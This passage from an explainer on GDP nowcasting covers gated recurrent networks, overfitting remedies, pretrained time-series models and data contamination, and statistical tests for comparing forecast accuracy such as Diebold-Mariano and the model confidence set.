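where hₜ is the state after month t. The weights are the same in every month, so a longer history doesn't require more of them. The drawback is that old information fades quickly. If u is 0.5, each step at least halves the effect of earlier data, and less than 0.5% of it remains after eight months. The derivatives that guide gradient descent shrink just as fast, so training can hardly pick up a link between growth and older data. This is the vanishing gradient problem.

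The gated recurrent unit (GRU), which dates from 2014, adds two gates that control how much of the state to keep. For one indicator x, one unit and a previous state p, the equations are:

- Update gate: z = L(w₁x + u₁p + b₁)
- Reset gate: r = L(w₂x + u₂p + b₂)
- Candidate: g = tanh(w₃x + u₃rp + b₃)
- New state: h = (1 − z)p + zg

The function L(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. The update gate sets how much of the old state the candidate replaces, and the reset gate sets how much of the old state goes into the candidate. Some software swaps the roles of z and 1 − z.

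Suppose training has produced z = L(−1 − 2x), r = L(2 + 2x), g = tanh(x + rp) and a nowcast of 0.2 + h. The indicator is the standardised growth of industrial production, with one value per quarter to keep the example short, and the state starts at 0.40. A calm quarter and then a slump give:

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator x | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| Update gate z | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| Reset gate r | 0.95 | 0.12 |
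| Candidate g | 0.71 | −0.96 |
| New state h | 0.44 | −0.89 |
| Nowcast (%) | 0.64 | −0.69 |

In the calm quarter, the update gate replaces only 12% of the state, so the new state is 0.88 × 0.40 + 0.12 × 0.71 = 0.44. In the slump, it replaces 95%, and the nowcast turns negative at once. The reset gate keeps the earlier good quarter out of the candidate, but this has little effect here, since the candidate would have been −0.92 instead of −0.96 with the gate fully open.

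If the update gate had stayed at 0.12 in the second quarter, the nowcast would have been 0.47%, and the network would have missed the slump despite the very poor production figure. The network learns the gate's weights from past quarters, and if few of those were slumps, it has little data from which to learn how far the gate should open in the next slump.

When the update gate stays nearly closed, the unit has a long memory. If z is 0.05 every month, 66% of the original state remains after eight months and 9% after four years.

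The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which dates from 1997, works in a similar way but has three gates and a second memory called the cell state. Its main equations are

c = (forget gate) × (previous c) + (input gate) × g

h = (output gate) × tanh(c),

where c is the cell state. The two gates in the first equation are independent, so the network can keep 90% of the old memory and also add 90% of the candidate. In a GRU the two shares always add up to one. The LSTM is therefore more flexible, but it needs four sets of weights where the GRU needs three.

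### More weights than quarters

With 70 indicators and 32 hidden units, one set of recurrent weights has 32 × 70 weights on the indicators, 32 × 32 on the previous state and 32 constants, or 3,296 in all. The totals, leaving out the 33 weights that turn the hidden units into a nowcast, are:

| Network | Weights |
|---|---|
| Perceptron, one month of data | 2,272 |
| Perceptron, eight months of data | 17,952 |
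| Elman network | 3,296 |
| GRU | 9,888 |
| LSTM | 13,184 |

A history of 27 years has only 108 quarters, so the GRU has about 92 weights for every growth figure it can be fitted to. Countless sets of weights would fit those quarters perfectly, but most would give useless nowcasts. Forecasters use several methods to make training less likely to produce such weights.

Early stopping limits how long gradient descent runs. The forecaster holds back some quarters, checks the error on them after each round of training, and keeps the weights from the round with the lowest error. The weights start small and grow during training, so stopping early has an effect similar to a ridge penalty. The weakness is that the held-back quarters come out of an already short history. If errors are independent and normally distributed, a mean squared error based on eight quarters has a standard error of about half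 its value.

A penalty on the weights works as it does in ridge or the lasso. Dropout randomly switches off some of the hidden units, for example 8 of 32, in each round of training. This prevents the network from relying on pairs of units whose errors cancel out only in the past data. All the units are on when the network produces the nowcast.

The forecaster can also shrink the network by adding a bottleneck layer, which first compresses the indicators into a few weighted sums, much as component methods do. Compressing 70 indicators into five sums and feeding those into eight gated units takes about 700 weights instead of 9,888.

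None of these methods removes the effect of the random starting values. The squared error has many local minima, points where no small change in the weights improves the fit, and different starts lead to different minima. Two runs on the same data can therefore produce different nowcasts. The usual remedy is to average many runs. If the random start alone causes a standard deviation of 0.3 points in a single run's nowcast, averaging 30 runs reduces it to about 0.05. Averaging doesn't reduce the error that comes from the short history, because all the runs share it. Picking the run with the best test results would be look-ahead, because those results weren't available when the nowcasts would have been made.

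### Five networks on US data

Németh and Hadházi (2023), in *GDP nowcasting with artificial neural networks*, compared five kinds of network on US quarterly growth: the perceptron, the Elman network, the LSTM, the GRU and the one-dimensional convolutional network (1D CNN). A convolutional network slides short filters along the months of data. For example, a filter with weights −1, 0 and 1 measures the change over two months. The weights are the same at every position, so the network needs fewer of them than a perceptron and responds to a pattern in the same way whenever it occurs.

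Németh and Hadházi used real-time vintages of more than a hundred monthly indicators, with data starting in 1960, so the networks had almost 200 quarters to train on from the start. Each network began with a bottleneck layer under a lasso penalty. This layer resembles partial least squares more than principal components, because training chooses its weights to predict GDP. They held back eight quarters for early stopping and averaged the nowcasts from 30 random starts. They did not include past GDP growth in the inputs.

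They made nowcasts with one, two and three months of data for the quarter, and measured the errors over 2012–2019 and over 2012 to mid-2024. One benchmark was a dynamic factor model with only four indicators: industrial production, personal income, sales and employment. The other was what they call a constant growth model. Its errors are too large for a fixed growth rate but fit a random walk in quarterly growth. These are the RMSFE ratios against that benchmark, with eight months of inputs:

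| Model | 2012–2019: 1 month | 2 months | 3 months | 2012–2024: 1 month | 2 months | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic factor model | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Perceptron | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 1D CNN | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Elman network | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| LSTM | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
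| GRU | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

In the calm period, the GRU was the most accurate, but the differences were small. With three months of data, its RMSFE was 0.30 percentage points, compared with 0.32 for the factor model and 0.34 for the perceptron. None of the networks beat the factor model by a statistically significant margin. All of the ratios would also look worse against a stricter benchmark. Growth had a standard deviation of only 0.36 points in those years, so always forecasting the period's average would have been nearly as accurate as using the networks, although nobody knew that average in advance.

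Including the pandemic reversed the ranking. With three months of data, the GRU's RMSFE was 1.52 points, the factor model's 1.02 and the convolutional network's 0.53. Judging from the reported figures, the 18 quarters from 2020 onwards account for about 97% of the GRU's total squared error. Over those quarters alone, its RMSFE was about 2.5 points and the convolutional network's about 0.8. Such reversals are a good reason to report errors separately for the periods before, during and after the pandemic, as Attolico does for Singapore.

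Németh and Hadházi recommend the convolutional network because it did well in both periods, but its lead is fragile. With two months of data instead of three, it was 8% less accurate than the factor model over the longer period. They tested 60 combinations of network, input length and month against the factor model over that period, and only two, both convolutional networks, were significantly better at the 10% level. If all the models had been equally accurate, about six would be expected to reach that level by chance.

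The convolutional network's nowcasts for 2020 at least have a sensible explanation. Németh and Hadházi used SHAP values, which divide the gap between a nowcast and the average nowcast into a contribution from each indicator. Labour market data made the three largest contributions to the nowcast of the second-quarter crash. By the third-quarter rebound, data on consumption, orders and inventories had replaced them, and no labour market series was among the top ten. This matches events, since production of consumer durables recovered within months while employment took 28 months.

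An earlier US study, which Németh and Hadházi summarise, found a similar dependence on crises. A perceptron's RMSFE was 17% lower than a factor model's from 1999 to 2018, but more than half of this advantage came in the five quarters from late 2008 to late 2009.

### Does long memory help?

To find out whether older data improve a nowcast, Németh and Hadházi gave each network 8, 18, 36 or 48 months of inputs. The shortest and longest gave these ratios against the random walk, with all three months of the quarter available:

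| Network | 2012–2019: 8 months | 48 months | 2012–2024: 8 months | 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 1D CNN | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Elman network | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| LSTM | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| GRU | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

Németh and Hadházi conclude that giving the networks a longer history does not help. Inputs of intermediate length sometimes did slightly better than eight-month inputs, but none of the gains was statistically significant in the calm period. The evidence is clearest for the recurrent networks, because their number of weights does not grow with the length of the input. The perceptron needs new weights for every extra month, so its loss of accuracy with longer inputs may reflect overfitting as much as the uselessness of old data.

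They also count the gated networks' poor results in the pandemic as evidence against long memory, and blame the extra weights. A GRU has three times as many recurrent weights as an Elman network of the same size, and an LSTM has four times as many. This is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if the gates had been fitted mostly to calm quarters and didn't open far enough in 2020. Early stopping could add to the problem if the eight held-back quarters were calm too. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. In another comparison on US data, an LSTM was among the best performers, so gated networks don't always fail at nowcasting GDP.

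### Pretrained models

Penalties, dropout and averaging all reduce a network's overfitting to a short history, while pretraining adds information from other series. A pretrained time-series model, also called a foundation model, has weights fitted once on a huge collection of series. In zero-shot forecasting, a forecaster gives the model the recent history of a new series, and it returns a forecast without further fitting. This works only if patterns in the training series, such as cycles and gradual recoveries, also occur in the new one.

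Many of these models use the transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots. A transformer cuts each series into blocks and uses a calculation called attention to set how much weight each past block gets. It gives every block a score, then converts the scores into weights proportional to eˢᶜᵒʳᵉ. For scores of 2, 0 and 0, the weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. A transformer's parameters stay fixed, but it calculates new attention weights for each input, whereas an autoregression applies the same coefficients every quarter.

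In March 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an international organisation owned by central banks, published a model of this kind called BISTRO. In *Introducing BISTRO*, Koyuncu, Kwon and colleagues (2026) describe starting from MOIRAI, an existing model pretrained on 27 billion observations. Only about 0.1% of these came from economics and finance, and MOIRAI did poorly on macroeconomic series, so they continued its training on 4,925 series from 63 economies. These included 1,699 exchange rates, 1,130 series on prices and earnings, and 554 from national accounts. In each round, they hid the most recent part of some series and adjusted the weights to predict it. Training a model from scratch on the BIS data alone gave worse results, so these series were too few to replace the original pretraining.

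BISTRO converts every series to daily data by carrying the last published value forward until the next release. This handles the ragged edge and mixed frequencies without bridge equations, and users can add indicators without refitting the model. An article in the BIS's quarterly review, *BISTRO* (2026), presents the model as a first estimate that requires few resources and a benchmark for purpose-built models, not as the definitive answer.

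Koyuncu and colleagues tested BISTRO on inflation, unemployment and GDP growth in 1995, 2005, 2015 and from 2023 onwards. For GDP, the model received only past GDP growth, so this was a test of forecasting and not of nowcasting from monthly indicators. The average RMSFE ratios against an autoregression were:

| Model and economy | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
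| BISTRO, average of 49 economies | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 1.44 |
| MOIRAI, average of 49 economies | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 2.12 |
| BISTRO, euro area | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| BISTRO, United States | 1.31 | 1.32 | 1.39 | 0.98 |

One quarter ahead, BISTRO beat the autoregression in 38 of the 49 economies, but not in the United States, where its error was 31% larger. The high average four quarters ahead comes partly from a few economies with ratios above 5. One step ahead, BISTRO also beat the autoregression on unemployment, with an average ratio of 0.85, but did worse on inflation, with an average ratio of 1.17.

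The choice of target may have helped BISTRO. The test used growth over the previous four quarters, which changes partly because the oldest quarter drops out. Suppose quarterly growth was −1.0%, 0.5%, 0.5% and 0.5%, so annual growth is about 0.5%. If growth is 0.5% again in the next quarter, annual growth jumps to 2.0%. An autoregression that uses only the latest annual figure can't predict this jump, but a model with years of history might. The test years also leave out 2008 and 2020, so the results don't show how BISTRO would handle the kind of quarter in which the US networks differed most.

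In *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*, Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025) tested three pretrained models, Chronos, Moirai and TimeGPT, on New Zealand's GDP, using only past GDP figures. They report that the models could match or beat the central bank's benchmark models, which use many indicators. The pretrained models lost accuracy during sudden shocks but recovered faster than classical models.

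### When the training data include the test period

A pretrained model's training data may include the quarters used to test it, whereas an expanding-window test trains the model only on earlier quarters. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, call this problem temporal contamination. They distinguish it from revision bias, which arises when a model trains on revised figures that no forecaster had at the time. Revision bias also affects ordinary pseudo-real-time tests, but users of a pretrained model can't fix it by supplying old vintages, because the revised data have already shaped the model's weights.

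Removing the target series from the training data isn't enough to prevent contamination. A model trained on German and Japanese data through 2020 has information about the size and speed of that year's collapse, even if it has never been trained on New Zealand's GDP. The first versions of Chronos, Moirai and TimeGPT came out in 2023 and 2024, so good results on earlier quarters may partly reflect such information. The risk is greatest for crises, which are the hardest periods to forecast from earlier data alone. Carriero and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which a newer version of Chronos had its largest advantage over a standard multivariate model during crises. A real advantage would be most valuable in those periods, but contamination could also produce an apparent one.

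Koyuncu and colleagues kept the test years out of BISTRO's training data but included the years between them, so when they tested the model on 1995, its training data ran up to 2022. Data from after a test year can reveal growth during that year, since the level of GDP in early 1996 shows roughly how much the economy had grown in 1995. Only the test from 2023 onwards used quarters later than all the BIS training data. The BIS data also do not account for revisions, which are large for GDP.

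One of the BIS's main demonstrations has a more direct problem, which is that the training data included the episode being forecast. In a forecast dated June 2021, BISTRO predicted that US inflation would persist, while an autoregression and MOIRAI predicted a decline. Koyuncu and colleagues reply that the series had no labels, that training used monthly instead of annual inflation rates, and that a model which had memorised the data would have reproduced the surge exactly. Their argument rules out perfect memorisation, but training on dozens of countries where inflation kept rising in 2021 could still have made the model more likely to predict persistence.

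Carriero and colleagues built MACROCAST to avoid both kinds of leakage. It is a recurrent network with about a million parameters, compared with 120 million for the newer version of Chronos. They first trained it on roughly ten million artificial series, including cycles, sudden jumps and random movements that return to an average. Then, for each past date, they estimated factor models, autoregressions and similar models on the vintage available at the time. They trained MACROCAST further on data simulated from these models or resampled from the vintage. This second stage takes nine minutes per vintage, so they could repeat it throughout a test covering decades.

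In a real-time test on monthly US series, MACROCAST beat an autoregression in about 80% of the combinations of series and forecast horizon. It also did better than a dynamic factor model and at least matched the newer Chronos. This is good evidence that pretraining can help without leakage, although the test did not include quarterly GDP. The design may still benefit from some hindsight, because the researchers chose the types of artificial series in the 2020s, knowing what kinds of shocks had occurred.

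For models already trained on real data, the safest test uses only quarters after the training data end. The BIS data used to train BISTRO end in 2022, which leaves 15 quarters of US growth up to the third quarter of 2026. If BISTRO's errors are independent and normally distributed, the standard error of its mean squared error over those 15 quarters is more than a third of the mean squared error.

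## How to tell whether one model is more accurate than another

When two equally good models nowcast the same 40 quarters, one will almost certainly have a lower RMSFE. To judge whether the gap in accuracy is more than luck, forecasters compare its size with how much it varies from quarter to quarter.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

The standard test, which Diebold and Mariano introduced in 1995, starts from the loss difference. For squared errors, the loss difference in quarter t is

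dₜ = (error of model A)² − (error of model B)².

A positive value means that B was more accurate in that quarter. If the differences over n quarters have an average of d̄ and a standard deviation of s, the test statistic is

t = d̄ / (s/√n).

The denominator is the standard error, which measures how far the average typically differs from its true value by chance. If the two models are equally accurate on average, t falls outside ±1.96 in about 5% of tests, so forecasters call a value outside that range significant at the 5% level.

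Suppose the average difference is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.25 over 40 quarters. An average of 0.05 is roughly the gap between RMSFEs of 0.50 and 0.45 percentage points, an improvement most forecasters would value. The standard error is 0.25/√40 = 0.04, so t is about 1.3 and the lead could easily be luck. Since t grows with the square root of n, it would reach 2 only after 100 quarters, or 25 years, if the average and standard deviation stayed the same.

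Even 100 quarters are too few to detect a true difference of 0.05 reliably. The estimate falls below 0.05, and so short of significance, in about half of all samples. Detecting the difference four times out of five takes about 196 quarters. With 40 quarters, the test detects it only about one time in four, so an insignificant result is very weak evidence that two models are equally accurate.

A lead of a given size is easier to detect between similar models, because their shared errors cancel out when one model's errors are subtracted from the other's. If s were 0.10 instead of 0.25, a lead of 0.05 would reach a t-statistic of 2 after only 16 quarters.

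### Autocorrelation and short samples

The formula for t treats each quarter as separate evidence. But a model that misjudges a recession often does so for several quarters in a row, which makes the loss differences autocorrelated. The usual correction replaces s² with an estimate of the long-run variance:

c₀ + 2[(1 − 1/M)c₁ + (1 − 2/M)c₂ + …]

Here c₀ is the variance of the differences, c₁ is the covariance between neighbouring quarters, c₂ is the covariance between quarters two apart, and so on. The forecaster chooses the cut-off M, beyond which the weights are zero. If neighbouring quarters have a correlation of 0.3 and M is 2, the variance in the example rises by 30%, and t falls from 1.26 to 1.11.

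The declining weights keep the variance estimate positive. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) shows that standard tests of this kind can frequently produce a negative variance estimate for forecasts several periods ahead, in which case the t-statistic can't be calculated.

A short sample needs a further correction. The best-known one, from 1997, multiplies t by √((n − 1)/n) for forecasts one period ahead and compares the result with Student's t distribution. With 40 quarters, this only lowers t from 1.26 to 1.25 and raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.02. For forecasts four quarters ahead, the multiplier for the same sample is 0.91.

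Neither step allows for error in the estimate of the long-run variance, which also comes from just 40 quarters. In *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, Coroneo and Iacone (2020) use critical values that account for this error and find that the test then has the correct rate of false positives even in small samples. With M = 6 and 40 quarters, such a critical value is about 2.4.

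The Diebold-Mariano test is less reliable when the data are skewed. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, simulated a series with occasional very large falls and compared two forecasts, the average of the last ten values and a constant zero, that were equally accurate by construction. With 100 forecasts, the test with an autocorrelation correction found a significant difference in 16% of the samples, when it should have done so in 5%.

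An alternative is to divide the test period into a few blocks, average the loss differences within each, and run an ordinary t-test on the averages. Using two blocks reduced the false positive rate to 5%. But with only two averages, the t-statistic must exceed 12.7 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, so the test will rarely detect a real difference.

### Predicting which model will do better

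Two models can be equally accurate on average even if each is better in different conditions. Suppose A's squared error is 0.05 lower than B's in six quarters out of seven, and 0.30 higher in the seventh, when a business survey has just fallen sharply. The average difference is zero, so the Diebold-Mariano test would not detect a difference. But a forecaster could be more accurate than either model by using B after the survey falls sharply and A otherwise.

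*Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2003) sets out a test whose null hypothesis is that nothing known when the forecasts are made helps predict which will be more accurate. The forecaster picks a few variables, such as a constant and the latest change in the survey, and regresses the difference between the two models' losses on them. In the simplest version, the statistic is n times R², where n is the number of quarters and R² is measured around zero instead of the average. With two variables, the 5% threshold is 5.99, so an R² of 0.20 over 40 quarters is significant because it gives a statistic of 8. The forecaster can then use the fitted regression to choose between the models for the next quarter.

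Giacomini and White also compare whole forecasting methods, which include the model, how the forecaster estimates its coefficients and how much history the estimate uses. This matters when one model contains the other, as when a forecaster adds 100 indicators to an autoregression. If the indicators are useless, the two models would be equally accurate if the forecaster knew the true coefficients, but the larger one forecasts worse because the forecaster has to estimate 100 more coefficients.

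To apply their test, Giacomini and White forecast eight monthly US series using 146 variables. For real activity, Bayesian shrinkage, which is related to ridge regression, was generally the most accurate. A procedure that selected individual predictors was often less accurate than even an autoregression or a random walk. For prices, they could not distinguish the accuracy of the methods they compared from that of an autoregression.

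The theory behind the test requires an estimation window of limited length, which rules out the expanding window used in most nowcasting exercises. Researchers often apply the test anyway, as Attolico does for Singapore.

Zhu and Timmermann object that the null hypothesis of equal expected accuracy in every quarter is practically never true. If the two nowcasts are a and b and growth is y, the difference between their squared errors is (a − b)(a + b − 2y). When the nowcasts differ, the expected value of this difference is zero only if expected growth lies exactly halfway between them. If model A nowcasts 0.3% and model B 0.7%, expected growth would have to be 0.5%, and it would have to lie at the midpoint in every other quarter too. Since both nowcasts contain estimation errors, growth would have to depend on those errors. A failure to reject the null hypothesis therefore means only that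 there are too few data. A significant result can still point to a useful rule for switching between the models, which the forecaster should then check on new quarters.

Such tests can also mislead about average accuracy. McCracken (2020), in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, constructed a case in which the statistic grows without limit as the sample grows, even though the null hypothesis of equal accuracy is true, so a false positive eventually becomes certain.

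### The model confidence set

Nine models form 36 pairs, and testing each pair separately produces a tangle of results. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, developed a procedure that compares all the models together:

1. Test whether all the models still in the set are equally accurate.
2. If the test does not reject this, stop. The remaining models are the model confidence set.
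3. If it does, remove the model with the worst record and return to step 1.

One way to find the model with the worst record is to calculate a t-value for each model's average loss relative to the average of all the models, and take the largest. Because this is the largest of several t-values, it needs a higher threshold than 1.96. The researcher estimates the threshold with a bootstrap, which recalculates the statistic on thousands of artificial histories built from the actual quarters.

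Here is an invented example with six models. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the one observed if the models still in the set are equally accurate.

| Order of removal | Model | p-value of the test | p-value for the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random walk | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | Autoregression | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 3 | Lasso | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 4 | Random forest | 0.15 | 0.15 |
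| 5 | Ridge | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Last | Partial least squares | – | 1.00 |

The last column gives the highest p-value up to and including that step. At the 10% level, the procedure removes three models and stops, so the 90% confidence set contains the random forest, ridge and partial least squares. The lasso has 0.04 instead of 0.02 because at the 3% level the procedure would have stopped one step earlier and kept the lasso.

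In a large enough sample, a 90% set contains the best model, or all of them if several tie, at least 90% of the time. Partial least squares has a p-value of 1.00 only because it was the last model left, so the value does not mean it is certain to be the best. The set also depends on which models the researcher entered and how they measured the loss.

A model that stays in the set has not been shown to be worse than the others, but that doesn't mean it is equally good. Suppose that over 40 quarters one model's squared error exceeds the average across models by a mean of 0.08, and this gap has a standard deviation of 0.2. Its t-value is 2.5, so it may well be removed. Another model has a mean gap of 0.5, but one very bad quarter raises the standard deviation to 4. Its t-value is only 0.8, so it can stay even though its mean squared error is much larger.

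The data often contain too little information to narrow the set to a few models. Hansen and colleagues applied the procedure to forecasts of US inflation and got a fairly small set for an early period of volatile inflation. The later, calmer period contained much less information about which model was best. GDP nowcasts usually have to be compared over far fewer observations than monthly inflation forecasts.

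### When a few quarters decide the ranking

Siliverstovs (2021), in *Gauging the Effect of Influential Observations on Measures of Relative Forecast Accuracy*, nowcast euro area growth from 2006 to the third quarter of 2020. He compared a dynamic factor model with an autoregression and with a forecast that always equals past average growth. Converted to RMSFEs in percentage points of quarterly growth, his results are:

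| Period | Quarters | Past average | Autoregression | Factor model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansions | 45 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Recessions before 2020 | 11 | 1.46 | 1.40 | 0.76 |
| First three quarters of 2020 | 3 | 10.3 | 18.6 | 6.3 |
| All | 59 | 2.42 | 4.24 | 1.49 |

Over the whole period, the factor model's RMSFE was 39% lower than that of the past average. But it was the least accurate of the three in the 45 quarters of expansion. The three quarters of 2020 account for 92% of its total squared error.

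A cumulative error plot shows the running total of the loss differences between two models, so a steady advantage appears as a steady slope and a single lucky quarter as a jump. Siliverstovs found large jumps in the last quarter of 2008, the first quarter of 2009, and the second and third quarters of 2020. He also suggests sorting the quarters by the size of the difference and recalculating the relative error as each one is added, which shows how many quarters a reader would have to remove to reverse the ranking.

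A model's relative error can get worse when a quarter is added, even if the model was more accurate than the benchmark in that quarter. In the first quarter of 2020, the factor model had a squared error of 14.7, compared with 16.9 for the past average, a ratio of 0.87. Its ratio in the other recession quarters was much lower, so adding this quarter raised its relative error.

Absolute errors give extreme quarters less influence than squared errors do. The factor model missed growth in the third quarter of 2020 by 7.6 points, about 25 times its typical error in an expansion. With squared errors, that quarter counts as much as about 640 ordinary ones. But the nowcast that minimises expected absolute error can fail to reflect the risk of a slump. If growth has a 90% chance of being 0.5% and a 10% chance of being −3%, a nowcast of 0.5% minimises the expected absolute error, while 0.15% minimises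 the expected squared error.

García-Albán and González-Astudillo compare the logarithms of squared errors, so that halving an error counts the same in a crash as in a calm quarter. The drawback is that a negligible improvement, such as cutting an error from 0.02 to 0.01 points, counts as much as cutting one from 8 to 4.

### Leaving out the pandemic

An extreme quarter also weakens the Diebold-Mariano test. Suppose model B's loss is lower than model A's by 0.10 on average over 40 quarters, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.25, which gives a t-statistic of 2.5. If B's loss is then lower by 10 in a crash quarter, the average difference more than triples, but t falls to 1.4 because the standard error rises proportionally more. If B's loss were lower by 100 in that quarter, t would be 1.0.

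Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, prove that this holds in general. As the one difference D grows, the average and its standard error both approach D/n in size, so t approaches 1 or −1 and the test cannot find a significant difference. They also show this with nowcasts of US nominal GDP, comparing the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a naive forecast of no growth. The test found the professionals significantly more accurate when the pandemic was excluded, but found no significant difference when it was included.

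Iacone and colleagues therefore recommend leaving such short periods out of the main test and examining them separately. For a crash quarter whose date is known, they take the loss difference, subtract the average and square the result. If this value exceeds 95% of the corresponding values from ordinary quarters, they conclude that the models' relative accuracy in the crash was different from usual.

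The argument for including the pandemic in a comparison is that a nowcast is most valuable when output is collapsing. The extreme quarters can also help show how to run a model, such as whether to re-estimate it. In the third quarter of 2020, euro area output grew by 12.7%. Siliverstovs got a nowcast of 5.1% from a factor model re-estimated with the pandemic data, but only 2.7% when the coefficients were kept at their pre-pandemic values.

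It is also hard to decide where to stop excluding quarters. Leaving out 2020 barely changes the ratio of the factor model's RMSFE to that of the past average, from 0.61 to 0.62. Leaving out the earlier recessions as well raises it to 1.15, which makes the factor model less accurate than the past average. A researcher who decides which quarters are abnormal after seeing the errors can therefore choose which model appears more accurate.

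It is better to choose the excluded quarters in advance, run the significance test on the rest, and report the nowcasts for the excluded quarters next to the outcomes. Two or three crash quarters are too few for a significance test, but a central bank can still learn from them which model's nowcasts showed the collapse.

### The best of many models

Suppose nine models are as accurate as a benchmark, and a researcher tests each against it at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one result is significant is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. In practice, the tests share the benchmark's errors and the models share indicators, so the probability is usually lower, though still well above 5%.

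The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For nine tests, this raises the threshold for t from 1.96 to 2.77. In the first example, with an average difference of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.25, reaching that threshold would take 192 quarters instead of about 100. White's reality check (2000) and Hansen's test of superior predictive ability (2005) are less conservative because they use a bootstrap to account for the correlation between the models.

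Choosing the best of several models also exaggerates its lead. With a standard error of 0.04, the best-scoring of nine independent models will appear to beat an equally good benchmark by about 0.06 on average, which is more than the lead of 0.05 in the example.

A study usually makes more comparisons than there are models in its final table. Nine models, three benchmarks and four sub-periods make 108 comparisons, of which about five would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Versions that the researcher tried and dropped also count, and readers rarely learn how many there were.

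### Look-ahead that changes the ranking

None of these tests can detect look-ahead, because they take the recorded errors as given. If look-ahead reduced every model's errors equally, the ranking would stay the same, but the reduction usually differs between models.

Testing a model on revised data can make it look more accurate than it would have been in real time. Suppose a model gives industrial production a coefficient of 0.5, and later revisions to production have a standard deviation of 0.4 points. If the revisions are unrelated to the model's other errors, using first releases adds (0.5 × 0.4)² = 0.04 to its mean squared forecast error (MSFE). A pseudo-real-time test uses revised data and so leaves out this added error, which would cancel most of a lead of 0.05 over a model that uses only surveys. Seasonal adjustment has a similar effect because agencies re-estimate seasonal patterns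 every year, so today's figure for March 2015 depends partly on data from later years.

Standardising each indicator over the full sample also uses data that weren't available at the time of the nowcast. If an indicator has a standard deviation of 1 over 98 quarters, then records a fall of 15 and a rebound of 12, the fall is 15 standard deviations by the earlier quarters but only about 7 by all 100. The model is therefore tested on a much milder crash than it would have faced at the time. This changes the nowcasts of penalised regressions, component methods and neural networks, but not those of least squares or ordinary decision trees, which don't depend on the scale of the indicators. Attolico avoids the problem by restandardising the indicators every quarter.

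Tuning on the test period favours flexible models. If a researcher tries every combination of five values per setting and keeps the best test result, ridge regression, with one setting, gets five attempts and a boosted model with three settings gets 125. The boosted model therefore has many more chances to score well by luck.

### Weak benchmarks

Even a significant lead over a benchmark is weak evidence of accuracy if the benchmark is poor. Siliverstovs's autoregression predicted a 17.8% fall in euro area output for the third quarter of 2020, because estimating it on data that included the crash had made its coefficients explosive. The error for that quarter makes up 88% of the autoregression's total squared error. Over all 59 quarters, the factor model's RMSFE ratio is 0.35 against the autoregression but 0.61 against the past average. Before 2020, the two ratios were almost the same, at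 0.64 and 0.62.

A small change in the definition of a benchmark can reverse a conclusion. Two earlier studies of US inflation reached different conclusions about whether economic models could beat a forecast of no change. Hansen and colleagues traced the difference to how each study defined "no change". In one study, the forecast repeated the past month's inflation rate, and it never entered the model confidence set. In the other, it repeated the past year's rate, and in the later period it had the lowest mean squared error of all the forecasts.

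## What comparisons in different countries find, and why they disagree

Studies differ on which family of nowcasting models is most accurate. *Nowcasting GDP using machine learning methods* (Kant, Pick and de Winter, 2024) found that a random forest gave the best nowcasts of Dutch GDP on average. *Benchmarking Econometric and Machine Learning Methodologies in Nowcasting* (Hopp, 2022) tested 12 methods on US GDP and ranked an LSTM first and a Bayesian vector autoregression second. A vector autoregression predicts each series from past values of all the series, and the Bayesian version shrinks the coefficients much as ridge regression does. *Nowcasting New Zealand GDP Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (Richardson, van Florenstein Mulder and Vehbi, 2018) found the smallest errors with a neural network and with support vector regression, a method that ignores small errors when fitting past data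 and can fit curves.

Two International Monetary Fund (IMF) papers from late 2025 are less favourable to complex methods. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn (2025), in *GDP Nowcasting Performance of Traditional Econometric Models vs Machine-Learning Algorithms*, compared 18 models in six countries and concluded that traditional models, such as bridge equations and dynamic factor models, usually beat machine learning. The lasso and the elastic net were the best of the machine-learning methods. Cashin, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Proliferation in Nowcasting*, found the lasso best for China, but only when economic judgement guided its choice of indicators.

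| Study | Country | Test period | Indicators | Most accurate | Its RMSFE ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn | Six countries | 2018–2024 | 13–90 | Factor model (2 countries), bridge (2), lasso or elastic net (2) | about 0.2–0.8 |
| Cashin and colleagues | China | 2020–early 2023 | 166 | Lasso with judgement | – |
| Kant and colleagues | Netherlands | 1992–2018 | 83 | Random forest | 0.88–0.91 |
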